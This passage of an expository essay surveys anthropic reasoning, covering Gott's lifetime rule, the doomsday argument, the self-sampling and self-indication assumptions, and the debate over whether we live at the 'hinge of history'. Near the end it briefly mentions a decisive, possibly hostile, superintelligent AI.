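They take Mars as an example and suppose that life had half a billion years to begin there. If λ is large, life would almost certainly have appeared. If λ is 0.001 per billion years, the chance was 0.0005, so finding Martian life would favour the large value by 2,000 to 1. If λ is one in a million per billion years, the ratio rises to 2 million to 1. The early start could never favour a large λ by more than 15 to 1 in their optimistic case, however small the alternative value. Someone who gave a large λ only one chance in a thousand, and otherwise put λ at 0.001, would raise the probability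 of a large λ to 67 per cent after the discovery.

Life on Mars would be evidence that life is common only if it were unrelated to ours. Meteorites travel between Mars and the Earth, and if they had carried microbes, life on both planets would share one origin. A second, unrelated form of life on the Earth would be equally good evidence. Life around another star would be harder to interpret, because its significance would depend on how many planets astronomers had searched. Finding one inhabited planet among 10,000 suitable ones would suggest that life exists elsewhere but is uncommon.

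None of these discoveries would show that intelligence is common. The economist Robin Hanson argued that something must stop nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread through the galaxy, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. If life began independently on Mars, the origin of life is probably not the obstacle, which is then more likely to be in our future. Mills and colleagues reply that Hanson's argument depends on the hard-steps model, which they dispute.

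## Predicting how long something will last from its present age

In the summer of 1969, before starting graduate work at Princeton, Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. As Gott tells it, he had no special knowledge of relations between East and West. He knew only that the wall was eight years old and that he had not timed his visit to see it built or demolished. He therefore treated his visit as a random moment in the wall's lifetime, with a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the lifetime is over, so the future is three times as long as the past. At the end of it, the future is a third as long as the past. Gott told a friend that the wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

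Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it to estimate how long the human species will survive. The method applies the argument from typicality to moments instead of places.

### From a random moment to a forecast

Let r be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has passed when you observe it. Gott assumes that r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. It then has a 95 per cent chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end. The fraction still to come is 1 − r, so

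future ÷ past = (1 − r) ÷ r.

When r is 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when r is 39/40, it is 1/39 as long. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times the past. The future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever r is no more than 1 ÷ (1 + Y), which gives a more general rule:

probability of lasting at least Y times the past = 1 ÷ (1 + Y).

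Anything you come across has a 50% chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already existed, and a 10% chance of continuing for at least nine times that long.

Gott put the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years and predicted that the species would last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more. If it is 300,000 years old, the range becomes 7,700 to 11.7 million. (The doomsday argument, which is better known, counts human births instead of years.)

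Gott left out the two ends of the lifetime, but the same assumption would let him leave out any other 5 per cent instead. In the Noonday parable, a teacher concludes from Copernicus that we can't be living at the midpoint of history. Lacki calls this kind of reasoning an x-day argument, where x stands for any fraction of the whole. At the Berlin Wall, Gott could have left out the 5 per cent around the midpoint and predicted with 95 per cent confidence that the wall would not fall between 7.2 and 8.8 years later. By leaving out the 5 per cent around the one-third point, he could have excluded 14.3 to 17.9 years with the same confidence. Twenty such slices cover the whole lifetime, so for every possible future there is a 95 per cent prediction that excludes it.

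These predictions don't contradict one another, since each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. But they show that the probabilities don't depend on whether we think of the beginning and end as special times. Very long futures are improbable on Gott's assumption because they all require r to be below 1/40, which has a probability of only 2.5 per cent. That range has no upper limit on the future, which could be 40 times as long as the past or 40 million times.

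### The scale-free prior

Gott's derivation leaves out what you believed about the wall's lifetime before you learned its age. Bayes's theorem requires this prior belief, and Gott endorsed a Bayesian version a year later in reply to critics. The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006) set out that version in full in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*.

It starts from a scale-free prior, which gives as much credence to lifetimes between 1 and 10 years as to those between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. In symbols, the credence in a total lifetime T is proportional to 1 ÷ T. If you arrive at a random moment, every age up to T has a likelihood proportional to 1 ÷ T, and ages above T are impossible. The posterior is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ T² for all lifetimes longer than the present age. The integral of 1 ÷ T² from any length N to infinity is 1 ÷ N, so

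probability that the total exceeds N = present age ÷ N.

The wall had a chance of 8 ÷ 10⅔, or three in four, of lasting at least 10⅔ years, and a chance of 8 ÷ 32, or one in four, of lasting at least 32. The chance that it would last between 10⅔ and 32 years was therefore 50 per cent, the figure Gott gave his friend. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) points out that the statistician Harold Jeffreys had solved a similar puzzle in 1939. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram with the number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, the same formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the town has at least 200.

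The likelihood is lower for longer lifetimes, whatever the moment of observation, because the probability is spread over more moments. Lacki finds the same penalty in every Bayesian x-day argument. But the final numbers depend on the prior. If you had been sure in 1969 that no such wall could last more than 40 years, and had otherwise kept the scale-free prior, you would have put the chance of more than 24 further years at about 6 per cent instead of 25.

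Monton and Kierland's best reason for using the scale-free prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that it is the only prior that leaves your predictions numerically the same when the date or the time scale changes. If you thought a geyser had been erupting for ten minutes and then notice that the stopwatch beside it reads ten years, you keep the numbers in your forecast and replace "minutes" with "years". That is reasonable for someone who has no idea whether geysers erupt for minutes or centuries, but few people know so little about how long walls last.

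### Old dogs and other known lifespans

The physicist Carlton Caves read about the rule in the *New Yorker* and was astonished that Gott seemed to recommend it for everything. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) applies the rule to things whose lifespans we know. The rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday one chance in two of living past 100 and one in three of living past 150. In another example, terrorists tell you that poison gas will fill your cell 30 minutes after a timer starts, and you wake to find that the timer has been running for 20. The rule gives you two chances in three of surviving at least ten more minutes and one in two of surviving 20.

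Gott agrees that lifespan data give better forecasts when we have them. He compares three 95 per cent predictions for Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days when the 1993 paper came out. The rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death and removal narrowed the range to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days later, so all three predictions were right, and the ones that used more information were narrower. Monton and Kierland think Caves was uncharitable to read the rule as universal.

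But Gott had also applied it to himself, to New York plays and to the Soviet Union, and Caves thought that people know something about how long all of these last. He proposed a bet, and in December 1999 he deposited a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, six of them more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of these dogs, Caves offered to pay Gott $2,000 if it lived that long, and Gott would pay him $1,000 if it did not. If Gott trusted the rule, he should have expected to gain $3,000 overall, with only a 7 in 64 chance of losing money.

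Gott turned down the bet, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" and calling this one biased (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its age when the bet was offered. Under Gott's rule, the chance of that outcome was one in 64.

Gott replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that the rule is for a dog picked at random from all 24. The rule does well on that test. Four months after the list was compiled, every dog had outlived the lower limit, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of passing the upper one.

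Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that Gott's rule holds for a whole collection of things, but argues that it can't be used to forecast how long something of a known age will last. If every dog lived for exactly 12 years and you met dogs of all ages, half of them would be under six and have more life ahead of them than behind, so Gott's rule would be true of the dogs as a group. But a ten-year-old dog would have two years left, and nobody who knew its age should give it an even chance of another ten. Gott also knew the Berlin Wall's age, so his visit was no longer at an unknown point in its history.

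Caves also found that the Bayesian version leaves out how much more likely an observer is to come across something long-lasting. Suppose half of all geysers erupt for one hour and half for 100 hours, starting at random times. You come across one that has been erupting for 30 minutes. Someone who starts with equal credence in the two kinds and applies Gott's likelihood will favour the short kind by 100 to 1. But a random visitor is 100 times as likely to find a long eruption in progress as a short one. The two factors cancel, so the odds are even again, and the age only rules out eruptions shorter than 30 minutes.

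To get Gott's forecasts after this correction, you need a prior proportional to 1 ÷ T² for all the things that ever exist. Caves allows this prior when you can't identify any time scale, and then calls Gott's rule "your best bet", but he thinks such cases are rare. The Chicago Cubs won baseball's World Series in 1908 and not again until 2016. In 2008 the rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 clubs had the same chance every year, the probability was 3.5 per cent. Players, managers and owners change in far less than a century, which is a reason to expect a drought to end sooner.

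### Monton changes his mind

In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) argued that Gott had no right to assume that humanity won't last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian reasoning, and that the argument refutes itself. In January 2005, Monton added a note to the paper's web page saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" in the absence of other information.

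By then Monton and Kierland had written their paper, which defends less than Gott claimed. If you knew nothing about geysers and arrived at a park where one had been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years, you would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed if the second did. So you should expect the second to go on for longer. Monton and Kierland call this a Gott-like shift, and they think it is often justified even when Gott's exact numbers aren't. For example, it is reasonable to expect a couple who have been married for years to stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago, but no one should give a couple married for one minute an even chance of separating within the next minute.

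Monton and Kierland answer Caves's correction by asking which geysers the prior describes. If it describes only the geysers now erupting, rather than all those that ever will, it needs no correction. This is consistent with Caves's mathematics, because a prior of 1 ÷ T² for all geysers becomes 1 ÷ T for those now erupting. Neither side can show which of these two groups a prior expressing ignorance should describe. Monton and Kierland say that rationality doesn't settle the question, and they base their choice on how natural it seems to treat the two geysers in the park alike.

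The intuition that old things will last may have another source, as they partly admit. Something that has lasted a long time probably has a durable cause, such as a pyramid's sturdy construction, that is likely to keep working. That is a good reason to expect a long future, but it relies on knowledge of causes, and Gott's argument is supposed to need only the age.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), in *Against the Copernicans*, found that the rule gives absurd results when applied to overlapping things. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives B a 50 per cent chance of running for another 10 weeks. The two plays have also been running together for 10 weeks, so the rule gives the same chance that both will run for another 10. This implies that if B is still running after those 10 weeks, A is certain to be running too. But the rule gives A only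 a 10/11 chance of lasting that long, so if the two plays were independent, the chance that both survived would be 1/2 × 10/11, or about 45 per cent.

Several readers replied that the rule can't apply separately to a combination and its parts, since the prior for one fixes the prior for the other. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but it means that a thing's age alone isn't enough to predict how long it will last. "Both plays are running" also has an age, so we have to decide which things get the scale-free prior.

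### Plays, presidents and extinct species

Sober (2003), in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, objects to the first step, the assumption that our moment of observation behaves like a random sample. He argues that this is a claim about the world, and that we can't assume it just because we lack evidence against it. Gott's successes with the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union are weak support, since the predicted ranges were so wide. Sober compares them to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. Gott's rule also makes sharper predictions, which look much worse. For example, the Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, and the rule implies that one in 40 repressive regimes of that age should last more than 1,950 further years.

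Monton and Kierland reply that Gott offers the rule for cases where data are hard to get, so Sober's advice to collect data is little help. They also think Sober would have to be equally unsurprised if either geyser stopped erupting. He could accept that, since for all a newcomer knows, eruptions that last ten years usually stop soon afterwards.

Gott has tested the rule on stage shows and political leaders. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95 per cent limits. Of the 313 heads of state and government in power when the paper appeared, the rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. Its success rate for the decided cases was 94.55 per cent.

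Sober's paper includes a finer test by an anonymous referee, who worked out where Gott's date fell in the runs of the 38 plays that had closed by the start of 2002. It fell in the first quarter of the run for 9 plays, the second for 11, the third for 7 and the last for 11. This is close to the even split expected from a random moment, though the six plays still open would have added mainly to the early quarters.

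These results support the claim that the date was not special. They don't show that age predicts the future, because Caves's imaginary dogs would pass the same tests. Gott himself calculates that the 95 per cent rule would be right for 96 per cent of the people alive in 1993. Yet older adults usually have fewer years left than younger ones, which is the opposite of what the rule implies. So the rule's being right for 95 per cent of world leaders is no evidence that long-serving leaders have more time left in office.

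A proper test would check whether older things go on to last longer than younger ones. Gott's examples suggest that they do. *Marisol* had been running for 7 days and lasted another 10, while *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. But these are a few plays he chose to mention. Gott also quotes a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which is better evidence. Of all the variables they examined, time already in power gave the most confidence in predicting how long a leader would stay.

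On extinction, however, Sober cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that within a given group of organisms, an old genus or family is about as likely to die out as a young one. Sober concedes that genera and families are not species, but the finding is a reason to doubt that the longer a species has existed, the longer it will continue to exist.

### When age is informative

Statisticians describe these patterns with the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still going will end. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) notes that this rate rises with age for people, stays constant for atoms and falls for technologies. Gott's rule corresponds to a hazard rate of 1 ÷ age, so something twice as old is half as likely to end tomorrow.

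The rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, but most people that age die within about five years. Age is highly informative here because the hazard rate, or risk of dying, rises with it. An older person can therefore expect less remaining life, whereas the rule predicts more.

A radioactive atom of a known kind has a constant decay rate, so its age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. Caves describes a similar case, an excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a one in five chance of lasting another hour. The true chance is 5 per cent, and it would be the same if the atom had been excited a second or a week ago.

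If you don't know what kind of atom you have, its age becomes informative again. Suppose its half-life is either one minute or one hour, and you give each a credence of 0.5. Its chance of surviving the first ten minutes is about 45 per cent. If it survives, it is almost certainly the long-lived kind, and its chance of surviving the next ten minutes is 89 per cent. The chance is higher because you have learned about which kind of atom it is, not because the atom has changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that this kind of uncertainty is enough to make a longer past predict a longer future, even for things whose hazard rate is constant or increasing.

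You can therefore use Gott's exact numbers only if you have no idea of the time scale and your moment of observation has no connection with the thing's beginning or end. Gott's example of a wedding fails the second condition, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland add that the rule still works if the moment is special in some other way. Suppose a ranger takes you to see a geyser turn purple, which happens once in each eruption. You can still use the rule, provided you don't know whether the purple phase comes early or late.

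The human species may not meet the first condition. Gott says we have no lifespan data for intelligent species, but we do have data for mammals, whose species last 2 million years on average. He calculates that if their risk of extinction doesn't change with age, a random mammal species has a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Gott finds it sobering that this upper limit is so close to the 7.8 million years his own rule gives for humans. The similarity depends, however, on our present age. If *Homo sapiens* were a million years old, his rule would give an upper limit of 39 million years, while the mammal data would still give 7.4 million.

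## Reasoning as if one were a random observer

The doomsday argument is better known than Gott's rule, and it starts from how many people have been born rather than how long humanity has existed. Brandon Carter devised it but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it from 1989 onwards. It uses your birth rank, your place in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. About 109 billion people have been born so far, so people alive today have birth ranks near 110 billion.

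Compare two hypotheses. On one, there will be 200 billion humans in total, and on the other 200 trillion. If you were equally likely to be any of them, your chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Your rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Suppose you are an optimist and had given the smaller total a credence of only 1 per cent. Your posterior is

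(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) = 10 ÷ 10.99,

or about 91 per cent. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, starts from 5 per cent and ends at 98. Bostrom puts our birth rank at 60 billion, but this makes no difference, because any rank up to 200 billion gives the same ratio.

With more than two hypotheses, the argument resembles Gott's. With a scale-free prior, the chance that the total number of births exceeds N is 109 billion ÷ N. An interval like Gott's then allows up to 4.3 trillion further births, 39 times the 109 billion so far. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, they would take about 33,000 years, compared with Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years for the species. Lacki considers births the more natural measure. Birth ranks are spread evenly by definition, but a random person's date is not a random moment, because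 most people in a growing population live near the end.

### The self-sampling assumption

The argument depends on the idea that you were equally likely to be anyone. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class, the group among which you count as typical. The rule doesn't require you to believe in a physical lottery, such as Bostrom's example of a time-travelling stork that could have dropped you in any century.

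In some cases the rule is hard to reject. Suppose you are one of a hundred prisoners, each in a separate cell, and 90 of the cells are painted blue on the outside and 10 red. You should be 90 per cent confident that your cell is blue. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win. But this example alone doesn't support the doomsday argument, because the prisoners don't know which cell they are in, whereas we know our place in history.

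Bostrom therefore describes a second dungeon. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops, and if it lands heads, it creates 99 more people in cells 2 to 100. You wake in a cell and give heads a credence of 1/2. Then you step outside and see that your cell is number 1. You were certain to be in cell 1 if the coin landed tails and had a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed heads, so your credence in tails rises to 100/101. Anyone who accepts each step has accepted the form of the doomsday argument.

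Cosmologists seem to need a similar rule. If the universe is big enough, someone makes each possible observation, including mistaken measurements of the strength of gravity. The mere fact that someone made an observation is then no evidence for or against any theory of such a universe. With SSA, a cosmologist can ask what fraction of observers would see what we see, and favour theories on which that fraction is high.

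The rule also has consequences that few people can accept. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve as the first two humans, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. On ordinary evidence, Eve has an even chance of becoming pregnant. But if she does, she and Adam will have been the first two people out of billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so she should put the risk at less than one in a billion. By the same reasoning, if Adam firmly intends to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, he can expect the deer to appear.

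Bostrom argues that SSA gives Adam a reason to believe that a deer will come, but no power over deer. That belief is still absurd, since Adam may know exactly how rarely wounded deer pass the cave.

### Choosing the reference class

The result depends on who belongs in the reference class. If it contains only people alive now, both hypotheses include the same 8 billion people, so your birth rank favours neither. If it contains only *Homo sapiens*, we can't tell from the argument whether our line will die out or evolve into something else.

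In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković use this freedom to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion. They suggest that a person's reference class can contain different observers at different times, depending partly on what the person knows. The argument then works only for people who make particular assumptions about their class, and Bostrom and Ćirković think its strange consequences are a good reason to avoid those assumptions.

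Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent, for the same reason as in their example of Wales and the wider world. Their reasoner, Alice, can run one doomsday argument for *Homo sapiens* and another for the genus *Homo* without contradiction. The forecast for the genus is more optimistic because her birth rank in it is higher.

Much of their argument depends on the condition that the class must include everyone the question is about. If Alice wants to know how many humans there will ever be, this condition excludes a class of only people alive now, and so rules out the escape that Bostrom and Ćirković prefer. Anyone who doubts that we should count ourselves as a sample of people not yet born will also doubt the condition.

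Brewer and colleagues accept that a larger total number of humans is less likely in proportion to its size. They defend this against an awkward case in which Alice discovers that she is the last human alive, and the same reasoning favours a small past population. They think she would be right to draw that inference, but that it would hardly matter because she would have much better evidence about the past than we have about the future.

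### The self-indication assumption

Another way to block the doomsday argument is to add the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. The idea is that a world with more people had more chances of containing you.

The optimist in the earlier example put the odds of the smaller total at 1 to 99. There are 1,000 times as many people if the total is 200 trillion, so under SIA the odds become 1 to 99,000. Learning your birth rank then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, which returns them to 1 to 99. The two effects cancel exactly for any pair of totals. Bostrom and Ćirković credit the idea to the physicist Dennis Dieks in 1992 and the exact result to Tomáš Kopf and colleagues two years later.

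SIA also has an embarrassing consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two equally plausible candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, under SIA, our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely to be true.

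The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA by accepting that the philosopher might be right, but suggested that we should consider a theory less likely the larger the universe it implies. He compared this to how we treat a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You refuse, and you would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so you must trust the promise less as it grows.

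Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such reluctance to believe in a huge universe. They also change the story so that Olum's suggestion no longer helps. The two theories now agree on the size of the universe, but one implies observers are a trillion times as densely packed. The philosopher bets at ten to one on the crowded theory, but the experiment favours the other. Since the experiment has one chance in a million of being misleading, the philosopher still thinks the crowded theory is a million times as likely, and bets again.

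Some people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, think we should accept SIA despite this objection. Lacki points out that the doomsday argument is equally presumptuous in the opposite direction, because it makes people extremely confident about distant times and places they have never observed.

Lacki shows how extreme that confidence can become. On some estimates, a civilisation spread over many galaxies could have more than 10⁵⁰ members, and the doomsday argument can count against such a population by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1. If astronomers announced that they had found such a civilisation, the argument would require us to conclude that they were lying, even if we had initially put the chance of that at one in a billion.

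### Solipsism and the difference between "someone" and "me"

Lacki also argues that using SSA without restriction leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Suppose your initial credence in solipsism is one in a billion. If solipsism is true, you could not have been anyone else, so the likelihood of your being you is 1. If everyone else is real, that likelihood is 1 in 109 billion. By Bayes's theorem, your credence in solipsism then rises to about 99 per cent.

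Lacki himself replies that a solipsist hypothesis should say which person is the real one, and before you considered who you are, it could have been anybody. If you divide your one-in-a-billion credence equally among 109 billion possible lone minds, only one of them matches you, which cancels solipsism's advantage. So the threat of solipsism is more a warning against careless uses of SSA than a refutation of it. The same reply doesn't work against the doomsday argument, because although any one of us could in principle be the only mind, nobody can be the 109 billionth human unless 109 billion humans have been born.

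Lacki answers the doomsday argument by separating physical facts from indexical ones. A physical fact is something an onlooker outside the world could describe, such as that a person wakes up on Monday. An indexical fact is about where or when the speaker is, such as that today is Monday. Lacki proposes that indexical facts do not directly test physical theories.

A version of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows the difference. Experimenters wake you either only on Monday (the short run) or on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday (the long run). When you wake up, you give each run a credence of 1/2. Then they tell you that it is Monday. Under SSA, the chance of it being Monday was 1 on the short run and 1/2 on the long run, so your credence in the short run rises to 2/3. Lacki thinks it should stay at 1/2, because you wake up on Monday in either case.

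Now suppose that in the long run the experimenters pick one of the two days and wake you only on that day. Your waking on Monday is then a physical event that might not have happened, and your credence in the short run should rise to 2/3.

Lacki argues that our position is like the one in the original experiment. Whether there will be 200 billion humans or 200 trillion, the first 109 billion are the same, and among them is a person with your memories and your birth rank. A person with those memories could hardly have lived in the Stone Age or in a distant interstellar future. Extra people born later would not have made your birth less likely.

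Brewer and colleagues disagree with Lacki about this step. In their method, the factor for a random choice among all observers produces the doomsday effect. To justify that factor, they imagine a programmer who writes software for analysing a user's memories and can't predict which observer will use it. They admit that it is somewhat strange to imagine not yet knowing your own memories. I think the best reason to side with Lacki is that we were never in the programmer's position.

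To explain how observations can test theories of an enormous universe, Lacki divides each theory into detailed versions that specify which observer sees what. Suppose 100 people at a conference each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. The urn contains either one ball, numbered 1, or ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. If it has ten, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible lists of who drew what, and in one-tenth of them you drew ball 1. Drawing ball 1 therefore favours the single-ball urn by 10 to 1, without assuming that you were a typical participant.

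Lacki's theory assigns a weight to each position people might occupy when they don't know which observer they are, and adjusts the weights as they learn more. In one variant of the Monday experiment, the theory favours the long run whether the experimenters announce Monday or Tuesday, which is the kind of result that cast doubt on SIA. Lacki concludes that a more robust theory is needed.

### An outsider who samples at random

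Even if we can't apply the doomsday argument to ourselves, an outsider might be able to apply it to us. Lacki imagines an alien who comes across humanity and learns how old it is. Whether humanity's age is evidence of a short future depends on how the alien found us.

If the alien visited one particular planet at an arbitrary time, it could easily have come before we evolved or after we died out. The longer we last, the more likely it was to find us. This cancels the penalty for a long history, as in Caves's geyser example, so the alien can't infer anything from our age about how much longer we will last.

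Now suppose the alien set out to keep looking until it found a civilisation. It was bound to find one, so it has no reason to favour long histories from the start. It has picked a random moment from the history of the civilisation it found, much as we do with a person's life when we ask a stranger their age. If all civilisations have the same lifespan, finding a young one is evidence that the lifespan is short.

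If the alien then told us its conclusion, we couldn't simply adopt it. The conclusion would be good evidence for us if the alien was the only one conducting a survey. But if many aliens visit civilisations at random times, some will arrive early even in a very long history.

### Is ours an unusually influential time?

A related argument concerns our importance rather than our survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if we act wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that we probably do not live at the hinge.

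MacAskill describes two views on which Parfit would be right. The first is that we live in a time of perils, because we have invented weapons that could destroy us but have not yet learned to control them or spread to other planets. The second, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that we will soon build AI that exceeds human abilities, and that whoever controls it, or the AI itself, could fix the values that govern the rest of history.

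MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He intends the definition to help people who want to do as much good as possible decide when to spend. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless opportunities are exceptionally good now.

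MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential million people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. If humans settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. Under SSA, your prior probability of being in the top million is then one in a million trillion (10⁻¹⁸), about the chance of three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

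This argument differs from the doomsday argument. SIA makes vast futures more probable, but in any vast future the great majority of people are still outside the top million.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022) objects in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was critical because we might not survive it. On MacAskill's version, if we knew that we lived at the hinge of history, we would also know that humanity has a vast future, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

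A natural repair is to claim only that the future population is astronomical on average, so it may turn out small, but then the prior is no longer tiny. If there are N people, SSA gives you a 1/N chance of being the most influential. When N is uncertain, your prior is the average of 1/N, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

Suppose N is 10¹¹ with probability 0.1 and 10²⁰ with probability 0.9. The average of 1/N is

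0.1 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹².

The average of N is about 0.9 × 10²⁰, and its reciprocal is about 10⁻²⁰. The correct prior is therefore about 90 million times as large as the tempting one. They differ so much because the small population contributes almost nothing to the average of N but nearly all of the average of 1/N.

Mogensen applies this to us. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, your prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or about one in 77,000. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

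The reply works against anyone who uses a large average population to dismiss the idea that we live in a critical time, but MacAskill's figure still holds for worlds in which we survive and the future is vast. In the example, nearly all of the prior probability of being the most influential person comes from the 10% chance that the population is small. If you learned that you were that person, then under SSA you should be almost certain that N was 10¹¹.

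Evidence that we are important would thus be evidence of an early end, as Mogensen argued in an earlier paper, *Doomsday Rings Twice* (2019). Adopting SIA cancels the penalty for your low birth rank, but the penalty for your high influence remains unless people born early tend to be influential anyway.

MacAskill's second argument relies on history. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long the future might be. We can do more good with our resources because we know more, and our descendants will know more than we do. They will probably have more influence, so we should pass our resources on to them.

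Mogensen points out that this makes us the most influential people so far, although at least 100 billion people lived before us. By SSA, the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000, so MacAskill's second argument starts from the sort of claim that his first gives us reason to distrust. Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but he treats founding a religion, which also spreads values, as a possible example of direct influence.

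Even if direct spending does more good every century, the good done by investing may have risen just as fast. In that case, the trend gives us no reason to wait.

### How much evidence it takes

A tiny prior is sometimes easy to overcome. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, but you can be nearly certain of the order once you have looked. MacAskill accepts this, but he thinks finding ourselves at the hinge of history is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would make you suspect that it hadn't been properly shuffled. For the hinge of history, the rival explanation is that we have reasoned badly. People tend to exaggerate the importance of what is happening around them. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

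To raise your credence that the present is pivotal from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, you need evidence that favours the claim by about 10 million to 1. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold favours its hypothesis by about 3 to 1. If the evidence is someone's judgement that the present is pivotal, its strength is limited by how often people make that judgement wrongly. If people in one of every hundred ordinary ages mistakenly think their own age is pivotal, the judgement can't favour the claim by more than 100 to 1.

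Our early place in history is different, because we can observe it directly. Suppose there will be a trillion trillion people, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the million most influential are all among the first 200 billion. You know that you are among the first 200 billion. Your credence that you are in the top million should be at least

0.1 × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one in 2 million. That is 500 billion times the prior of 10⁻¹⁸. The argument now depends on whether the 10 per cent is reasonable, which is an ordinary question about what gives people influence.

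MacAskill gives several reasons why early people might have more influence. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill them all, and messages reach everyone almost at once. Each person also controls a larger share of the world's resources than anyone could in an interstellar civilisation. He thinks these facts should greatly raise our credence that early people have more influence. But he doubts that living on other planets would protect us from a hostile superintelligent AI, the danger that worries specialists most, because it could follow us there.

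MacAskill considers economic growth the strongest evidence that our time is unusually influential. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so fast growth can't last. During fast growth, people invent dangerous or decisive technologies more quickly. MacAskill says that if you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth, you should think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that we are in the most influential 10,000 years. A 10,000-year period picked at random from the next billion years would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most influential.

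Evidence of this kind is better for identifying an era than a generation. If the 10 per cent is spread evenly over 10,000 years, this century gets a tenth of 1 per cent. That matters for MacAskill's decision about when to spend money, because money can probably be passed on to people living two centuries from now. To show that we should spend it today, someone has to argue that the critical years are now.

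The arrival of a decisive technology could do that. If powerful AI can determine the course of history, the years in which people build it are special however long the future lasts, and evidence that they are building it now is evidence about our own time in particular. In 2020 MacAskill objected that the case for this rested on informal arguments instead of data. AI has since advanced so quickly that the arrival of powerful AI is much less speculative. But the claim that it will let someone permanently fix the future's values still rests mostly on argument.

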